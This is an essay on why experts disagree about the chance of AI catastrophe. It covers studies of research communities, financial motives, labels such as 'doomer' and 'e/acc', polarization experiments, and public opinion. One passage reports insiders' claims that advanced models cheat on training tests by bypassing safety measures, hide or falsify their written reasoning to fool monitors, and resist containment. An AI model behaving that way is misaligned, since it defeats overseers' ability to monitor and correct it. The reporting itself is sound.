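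Ahmed's team chose to study one community in depth rather than explore parallel ones, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Machine learning also has its own prizes, jargon and influential funders. Urgency that spreads through forums may also be justified. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* takes a more mixed view, that researchers worried about existential risk got rid of academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is presumably criticism from people who don't already agree.

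### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, and many think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. They and AI safety researchers could challenge each other's assumptions, but the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how rarely they do so in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

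Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. About 90 percent of these matched keywords from only one of the two lists. They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

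In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with about half if people had teamed up at random. But 51 percent of the researchers belonged to neither group alone, because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages are exactly consistent with counting everyone as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left the mixed researchers out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side, which makes the divide look cleaner than it is.

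They also call the contact between the groups fragile because it depends on a few well-connected people. They checked this by comparing the real network with one in which they had randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

| | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics routes that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics routes that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
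| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The columns barely differ in the first two rows. A few prolific people hold this network together however you label its members, so their importance is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though a modest one.

The study can support the claim that many safety researchers and ethics researchers have few colleagues in common who might bring them the other side's arguments, but co-authorship doesn't measure opinion. Two people may never write together because one studies loan decisions and the other studies deceptive AI, and they could still give the same P(doom). The main argument between the fields is over whether concern about existential risk takes talent, money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and someone could agree that it does while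 putting the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

### Who gains from which opinion

People on every side of the debate accuse their opponents of having something to gain. Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and valuable. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

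The warning did not scare investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Companies that sell shares to the public have legal reasons to disclose serious risks. Anthropic's concern also predates its revenue. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Their worry is hard to explain as marketing because the company had no product yet, although a sincere belief can later become useful to a company.

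The opposite accusation is that people who build AI dismiss the risk because they profit from building it. Jensen Huang, who rejects Hinton's estimate, runs the company that sells most AI chips. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. Someone who makes that pledge has less to gain from the company's success, but still has a third of the equity, a salary and a career.

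If money made people dismiss the risk, industry researchers should give lower estimates than academics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction was 5 percent in both groups. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, staff at the leading companies were less skeptical than academics about AI that speeds up its own development. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the claim that money biases estimates, but most industry researchers don't work at the few companies with the most at stake. Money could also affect what people do without changing their estimates. An engineer could put the risk at 20 percent and still conclude that it is better for careful people like herself to build AI.

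Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf think industry affects what researchers publish. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes them as writing that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to limit what mainstream computer science can say. They are mainly concerned about limits on criticism of the industry's power. It is less clear which way such pressure would push published views on extinction, because some of the industrialists often talk about it themselves.

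Safety organizations also have a financial interest in the debate, because a group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its own research found the danger negligible. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more and more people are reconsidering whether the movement should "set the agenda for the AI industry".

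Most of the evidence for this accusation is about connections between people and funders. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that the hypotheses his team investigated were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." An organization that already spends money on a danger may not be the best judge of whether the danger is real. But Carlsmith's best-known report, from 2021, put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, which he later raised to above 10 percent. A funder that wanted alarming numbers could easily have found someone who would give higher ones. Many safety researchers could also earn at least as much doing other AI work, so they don't need to stay worried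 to make a living.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A motive affects how much we can learn from someone's statement, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you think a danger is as likely to be real as not. A company that would warn you 80 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, now warns you. You should raise your estimate from 50 to 80 percent:

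(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a company profits from warnings and would issue one 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, its warning should leave your initial estimate of 50 percent unchanged. The warning is not evidence for or against the danger, but you can still examine the company's arguments. The same goes for a chip manufacturer's reassurance.

Statements are more informative when the speaker sacrifices something to make them. Coxon left a job at Anthropic two months before its shares began trading, and on the first day of trading he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. His actions are good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

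### What company insiders believe

People inside the leading companies have strong incentives, but they also see things that outsiders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

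Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Second, developers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that monitors can spot dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

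Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold models back even when doing so hurts the company, but that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

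A news story's two dozen sources are too few to show what most employees think, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000. Worried employees probably also have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. And someone who thinks a model is unsafe to release may not have a high P(doom), since they could object only because criminals would use the model for hacking.

Anthropic has surveyed its staff more systematically, though not about catastrophe. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares employees' expectations with those of American adults. According to a Korean summary of the report, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees from every department responded in August 2026.

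| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

(The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.)

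The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labor market.

Work at Anthropic is unusual. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. After a year of working this way, an employee could reasonably expect faster change than someone who uses a chatbot to write occasional emails.

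Selection could explain much of this gap. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who doubt it have less reason to stay. Staff also differ from the general public in education and technical knowledge as well as experience, so a comparison with AI researchers at universities would have been more useful. The adults could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers, while staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

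### Whether access to unreleased models causes disagreement

Two reasonable people could disagree because one has evidence the other can't see. An insider who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't share the evidence behind an estimate, so an outsider has to decide how much to trust someone whose employer has billions of dollars at stake.

The gap between internal and public models gives this explanation some support, because anyone who judged AI by the models on sale would have underestimated it. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years, and Mills reports that recent advances have shocked the companies' own researchers.

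But access can't be the main cause of the disagreement over P(doom), which is much older than these models. Yampolskiy, Bengio and Yudkowsky became worried without working at any of the leading companies. Insiders who have used the same models still disagree about whether to keep training them. LeCun and Hinton both learned of the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI and drew opposite conclusions.

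The Anthropic survey also gives little sign that staff's knowledge of secret AI abilities explains why their expectations differ from the public's. If it did, staff should have rated today's AI much more highly than the public did, but the two groups mainly disagreed about the future. Staff may have been thinking only of released models when they answered, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Access also varies within companies. Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, now describes it as a massive organization "with many silos and secrets" and says he has very little idea what happens there overall. A staff survey counts both salespeople and alignment researchers as insiders, though probably only the researchers have watched an unreleased model try to deceive its monitors.

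A company could test how access to unreleased models affects employees' P(doom) by recording their estimates before they first use one and again a few weeks later, then comparing them with those of colleagues still waiting for access. Outsiders could do a slower version of this test by recording their own estimates before and after a powerful model becomes public. If access explains their disagreement with insiders, their estimates should move toward those insiders gave months earlier.

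## Labels and camps in the public debate

Most people outside AI research encounter the dispute over P(doom) as a fight between two teams rather than a range of probabilities. On 15 September 2026, two news outlets published guides to the people involved under almost the same headline: eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), which the news agency AFP wrote, and Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). These labels may only describe an existing disagreement, but they could also deepen it if people who hold a certain estimate begin to argue like members of a team.

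### Where the labels came from

The term "doomer" predates the debate over AI. By 2008, internet forum users were applying it to people who expected oil to run out and society to collapse soon afterward. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan began drawing the Doomer as a young man in a dark beanie who had given up, and journalists later applied the word to people who had lost hope over climate change. No single person seems to have brought it into the AI debate, where it is usually an insult, although a few people call themselves doomers. The word suggests despair, so it poorly describes people who write books and lobby governments in the hope of preventing a catastrophe.

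Around 2010, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys took the word "accelerationism" from the science fiction writer Roger Zelazny and applied it to ideas he opposed. It came to mean the view, associated mainly with the philosopher Nick Land, that capitalism and technology should speed up until they transform society. White supremacists later adopted the word for their attempts to make society collapse through violence. People who want faster AI have no connection to those attempts, but the shared name can hurt their reputation.

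The term "e/acc" dates to 31 May 2022, when, according to Know Your Meme, a Twitter user announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and one of the group replied with its name, effective accelerationism. A newsletter defining it appeared the same day. The name is a play on effective altruism, which the movement opposed from the start. An account called Beff Jezos described e/acc as what happens when machine learning engineers have "had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to control AI. Several of the early reactions in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* are from people asking what e/acc was.

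That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) based the movement on physics. Its founders think that the universe tends toward greater entropy (roughly, disorder) and that life speeds this up by using energy, so civilization should spread and use more energy. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. By then the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their profiles. Many people who added it probably wanted less regulation and had no firm opinion about the physics.

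"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is what e/acc supporters call their opponents. It suggests hostility to progress in general, and hardly anyone accepts the label. The word has spread beyond AI safety. 404 Media, for example, applied it to Donald Trump, whom accelerationists had supported, in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

"Booster" is an ordinary word for an enthusiastic promoter, and no one is known to have introduced it to this debate. It makes a person sound like a salesman, who may not believe his own pitch. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* also calls the boosters "true believers", which suggests nearly the opposite, that they are sincere.

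The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements share roots in eugenics. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that they coined the term to criticize such ideas, and that he uses it the same way. Hardly anyone accepts this label either. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that he had never met a cosmist.

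The label TESCREAL covers both doomers and accelerationists. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will see little difference between people who expect it to kill everyone and people who expect it to settle the galaxy.

### From a number to a team

The label "doomer" divides people into two groups, although P(doom) can be any number from 0 to 100 percent. If everyone above 10 percent counts as a doomer, someone at 9 percent and someone at 11 percent get different labels even though they nearly agree. The person at 11 percent gets the same label as Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99 percent.

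Labels also bundle separate beliefs about whether the danger is serious, whether powerful AI is close, and whether companies should stop building it. The popular picture of a doomer is someone who answers yes to all three questions, while an accelerationist says that powerful AI is close but answers no to the other two. The other six combinations of answers have no name, though well-known people hold some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer no to all three. Amodei thinks the danger is serious and powerful AI is close, and he runs a company that is trying to build it.

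AFP's guide nevertheless presents Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry, and adds that others call his position hypocritical. He may be a hypocrite, but the label makes the charge seem stronger. A doomer who builds AI is acting against his own camp's position if "doomer" means someone who wants AI stopped. But if it only means someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, he could sincerely believe that his company lowers that risk, and critics would have to show that he is wrong.

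Many labels imply a motive. According to AFP's summary, accelerationists told the public that they are fighting a well-financed doomsday "cult" and that doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* reported that the computer scientist Cal Newport coined "doom trolling" in June 2026 to describe AI companies' frightening statements. The term implies that the companies make these statements to get a reaction. Calling Amodei's warnings doom trolling is much the same as accusing him of exaggerating for money, but without appearing to make a claim that needs evidence.

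People can use labels to assign motives that nobody has established. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it gave no clear reason. One popular explanation was that effective altruists on the board had turned on the company's e/accs. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes this as a rumor that took the place of a clear explanation.

Labels may also make it harder for people to change their minds. Suppose an engineer with "e/acc" in his profile comes to think that the risk is 8 percent rather than 1. If he had only ever given a number, he could give a new one, but now he must also decide whether to keep the label, and his friends may ask why he changed his mind. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and there are counterexamples. Kokotajlo and Lifland have publicly moved their dates for AGI in both directions without anyone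 taking them for accelerationists. Perhaps people can revise their timelines freely as long as they keep the belief that defines their group.

Extreme statements also get more attention than moderate ones. Within roughly 48 hours of Coxon resigning with a warning about extinction, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who resigned over a 2 percent risk and stressed the uncertainty would probably have made less news. The public may then get its idea of each side from the members who sound most certain.

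### Experiments on group loyalty

In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed how little it takes to make people favor a group. They had schoolboys in Bristol guess the number of dots on a screen, then told each boy whether he belonged with the overestimators or the underestimators, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, and most gave more to the boy from their own group. The P(doom) debate also sorts people by whether their estimates are high or low, but Tajfel measured only how the boys shared money, so the study doesn't show whether such labels change people's estimates.

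Affective polarization is how much groups dislike each other, as distinct from how far apart their opinions are. In a 2015 American experiment, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked about a thousand people to choose which of two high school students should get a scholarship. When the applications revealed the students' political parties, roughly 80 percent of partisans chose the student from their own party, and it made little difference if the other student had better grades.

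Partisans will also put up with an unpleasant task to avoid each other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how long each of 608 Americans would reflect on their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party. They accepted only about half as much reflection to avoid an AI that represented a typical opponent. They had also misjudged what their opponents thought about the environment, and ten minutes of conversation with such an AI corrected some of these mistakes and made them feel more warmly toward the other party.

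Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence in a way that keeps a person in good standing with their group. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested for it in 2013 by asking 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of invented results. When the table was about whether a cream cured a rash, people who were good with numbers usually did better. Other participants were told that the same figures were about whether a handgun ban reduced crime. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and those who were best with numbers were the most divided.

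If the AI risk debate worked like the gun control debate, people who learned more would use their knowledge to defend their side, and the familiarity explanation would be much weaker. The long dispute between LeCun and Bengio is consistent with that pattern, but also with an honest disagreement between two very knowledgeable people. Kahan's result is also less certain than its fame suggests. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

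Reducing dislike may not bring opinions closer together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,982 people talked to AIs that played members of their own party or the opposing one. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them reduced affective polarization by about 11 percent, compared with talking to an ally who agreed. Even talking to an opponent who disagreed reduced it somewhat. But the conversations had no detectable effect on how far apart people's attitudes were. Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week project likewise hardly changed the skeptics' estimates.

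None of these experiments was about AI risk, and all but Tajfel's used American party politics. Party loyalty often begins in childhood and can last a lifetime, whereas the e/acc label did not exist before 2022. The idea that labels polarize the AI debate is therefore mostly an inference from other subjects. Researchers could test it by showing people the same paragraph, in which the writer gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They would tell some readers that the writer is a doomer and others only that she is a computer scientist, then compare how much each group trusts her. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

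### Hostility on Reddit

Few studies have directly measured polarization over AI, and the largest is mainly about art and chatbots. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it, and the other four discuss AI in general. After discarding deleted, empty and very short posts, the team used a language model to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The model also recorded whom or what each toxic post attacked.

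| Community | Posts labeled | Toxic | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30 percent of posts were toxic, nearly seven times the rate in the general communities. This is not very surprising, since Zhang and colleagues picked those communities because people go there to take sides. In general communities, angry people mostly attack the technology and the companies that make it, while in the pro-AI communities and the largest anti-AI ones they mostly attack each other. The pro-AI communities had a somewhat higher toxicity rate than the anti-AI ones, but rates varied so much between communities that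 the difference could easily be chance.

On 766 posts that people had also labeled, about a quarter of the posts the model labeled toxic were not toxic, and the model missed about a fifth of the toxic posts. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, and neither kind is nearly large enough to explain a sevenfold gap.

The toxic share of posts in these communities rose from 24.3 percent in 2023 to 30.3 percent in 2024, then stayed about level even as the communities kept growing. The number of usable posts rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. In March 2025, when a new OpenAI image generator let people turn their photos into imitations of Studio Ghibli films, the number of posts more than doubled but the toxic share barely moved. If labels created hostility that led to more hostility, one would expect the toxic share to have kept rising.

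Very little of this is about P(doom). The community whose name comes closest to the subject, r/AIDangers, supplied 1,467 posts, or 3.5 percent of the anti-AI total. Many of the other communities are for people who hate AI-generated pictures, or for people who hate those critics. Arguments about superintelligence are more likely to take place in r/singularity, which Zhang and colleagues counted among the general communities, and these were mostly civil. The study also can't show that labels caused any of the hostility, because people who are already angry may join communities with hostile names.

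Other studies describe how people argue without measuring how divided they are. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews conducted with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and on a computer analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. It identifies three recurring debates. The first is whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and this is the only one the popular labels refer to. The second is whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from training at a huge scale. The third is whether AI is a tool or something like a mind. A person's position in one debate need not determine their position in the others. Anthis and colleagues set out to build a theory, not test one, so their work can't show how often the positions go together.

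Measuring tone can also miss important parts of a debate. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) tracked Twitter discussion of an open letter about AI. The researchers saw that the conversation had changed, but software that scored posts as positive or negative missed the change, so they had to code the posts by keyword. People can express the same position angrily or calmly, and they can disagree politely about whether humanity will survive.

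### More than two camps

Most AI researchers are less certain than the labels for either camp suggest. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 64 percent gave some probability both to an extremely good long-run outcome and to an extremely bad one. Giving each outcome 1 percent was enough to count, so a person in this group could still lean heavily one way. The estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent, also look more like mostly low numbers with a long tail of higher ones than like two separate groups.

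People on the same side also give different reasons for their views. Truong and colleagues sorted podcast guests' arguments about existential risk into 70 causal stories, 38 on one side and 32 on the other. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans, came from only 12 speakers. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, came from ten. The language models that did the sorting may have split some stories too finely, but guests on each side clearly had many different reasons.

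Journalists noticed several groups early on. In March 2023, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* described "various factions", and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* warned that such groups "can be fairly fluid". Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* identified three. AFP's guide of September 2026 also has three, the two camps in its headline and a cautious middle. Eleven days later, NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides". Its illustration showed six people who are hard to divide into two camps: Gebru, Amodei, Hinton, the investor David Sacks, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the researcher Fei-Fei Li.

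The table combines the groups in these guides with some of the divisions inside them. Many people would fit in more than one row.

| Group | Examples | What they want or fear |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, and want to pause or stop | Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark | Superhuman AI that nobody can control |
| Worried, and building it | Amodei | A careful company should be at the front |
| Accelerationists | Andreessen, Sacks, Tan | Fast development and little regulation |
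| Skeptics about extinction | LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor | Ordinary engineering and safeguards will do |
| Cautious large companies | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Talk about safety, but as few rules as possible |
| Critics of present harms | Gebru | Discrimination and the power of AI companies |
| Nationalist populists | Bannon, Tucker Carlson | Rich technologists controlling ordinary people |

Some of these groups cut across political parties. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between libertarian technologists, who have allies in Congress such as Ted Cruz, and populists such as Steve Bannon. Within about a year, Cruz was calling the risk of extinction scary, while Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* reports that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth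 Warren took the same side on another AI bill. UnHerd portrays the Trump administration as divided into three camps, with the accelerationists having the most influence.

This is another reason to be careful with experiments on party loyalty. If a Republican hears the same warning from a Democrat he dislikes and a Republican he admires, he can't decide what to think from party loyalty alone. But even if Cruz and Sanders were both frightened of AI, they could still vote against each other on what to do about it.

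The two most famous camps, doomers and accelerationists, also share a history. An essay in Salon (2024) argues that doomers did more to speed up AGI than accelerationists did, because they popularized the idea, organized conferences about it and went to work for the companies now building it. As an example, Justen says that the person most responsible for warning the world about extinction also helped launch DeepMind. The essay is hostile to the doomers, and it is hard to know how fast AI would have developed without them. But the two camps do overlap in people, so they are probably less different in kind than their names imply.

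### In defense of labels

Some labels refer to real coalitions. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that give money to lawmakers of both parties who promote AI, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match their spending, according to AFP. Reporters need names for these groups to explain to voters why a bill failed, even if members of the same group disagree about theory.

A label can also help predict what a person believes. In Field's survey, people who held one of the beliefs that make up the tool view tended to hold the others. The correlations were modest, so guessing the other beliefs from one of them would often be right but also often wrong.

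People also choose some labels for themselves. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his profile, and others did the same to find allies and to say that they were tired of apologizing for technology. It would be condescending to avoid a name they like. "Doomer" and "decel", by contrast, are mostly chosen by opponents. People described as "doomers" object that the word turns a conclusion, which new evidence could change, into a kind of person.

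People who still use the word "doomer" reply that it has no good substitute. "AI safety" now covers work on bias and reliability by researchers who may think the risk of extinction is nonsense, and "AI pessimist" could mean someone who thinks AI will never amount to much. Some say they would gladly switch if the doomers agreed on another name. That would require agreement between people who think extinction is likely and people who think only that a 5 percent chance of it is too high.

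## Effects on public opinion, policy and research

Most people who hear experts argue about P(doom) can't check the arguments, so they have to decide what the disagreement means. One listener may conclude that the danger must be real if serious people fear it, while another may conclude that nobody knows anything. The best evidence on how audiences react comes from disputes about other subjects.

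In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed studies of how people respond to scientific uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects on audiences or no effect, while open disagreement among scientists had negative effects or none. An experiment Derek Koehler published in 2016 suggests one reason. He told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling a nearly unanimous panel from a divided one, even though they had the exact counts.

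A televised debate between LeCun and Yampolskiy could have a similar effect. Viewers might think that half of AI researchers put the risk at zero and half at 100 percent, when the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5 percent. The distortion may be milder than on subjects where experts nearly all agree, because AI researchers are divided.

### What Americans make of the risk

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of Americans' views on AI and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer, which not every survey offers.

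Many Americans also take the risk of extinction seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though they worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Neither number is a P(doom), because someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could still be concerned about it and call it a real possibility.

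We also can't infer from people's fear of extinction what they want done about it. The same Politico respondents were split on whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind other countries. People agree more on other goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many want it to prioritize protecting workers.

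Some campaigners have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to see how extinction relates to their own lives. They think concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. The team works for campaigning and policy organizations that want to mobilize the public, so it was looking for messages that move people, and its results don't show whether warnings about extinction are true.

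### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of existential-risk warnings often say that these warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies because they would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than a biased hiring program.

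In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Everyone lived in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. They randomly assigned each participant to see five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

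Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms.

| Study | What people rated about present harms | Difference from people who saw no headlines | Significant after correction? |
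|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |

(The correction allows for the fact that Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would probably have passed an ordinary test by luck.)

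Only the drop of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. That experiment's reported figures are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. People in every group were also more worried about present harms than about extinction, although they rated the two about equally for impact.

The experiments can't show what months of alarming news would do, because people answered immediately after reading five headlines. People could also give everything a high rating, whereas a reader who fears both extinction and deepfakes may still click on only one of the two stories.

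*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the distraction claim as refuted, which goes further than the data. In economics, complements are goods that people tend to buy together. The rise of 0.18 in the first experiment fits the idea that worries about AI also go together, but the later experiments did not clearly repeat it. The essay also criticizes Hoes for announcing the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom", but notes that any bias this reveals would have worked against the finding.

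Critics can accept the study's findings and still say that the distraction happens in institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation has a limited budget and a legislature has time for only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

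The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 shows how this could happen. It addressed catastrophic risk but would also have overridden state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but objected to overriding state laws, according to ArcaMax, because some of them "do far more for Americans" on matters such as child safety. If Congress had passed the draft, a law about future catastrophe could have removed protections against present harm. However, that objection came from a safety campaigner, and the main bills that followed in December did not override stronger state laws. One bill can't settle the dispute over institutions, which would require comparing budgets and laws over several years and estimating how much the other causes would have received anyway.

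AI researchers disagree about which danger gets too much attention. When Field asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said that people rule it out as impossible. Another said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third said that people blame rogue AI when the real problem is slow harm to society.

### "Doomer" as a political word

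By 2025, American officials were using the label "doomer". That August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. The administration's position wavered in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the White House considered a 90-day government review of new models before release, but that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected.

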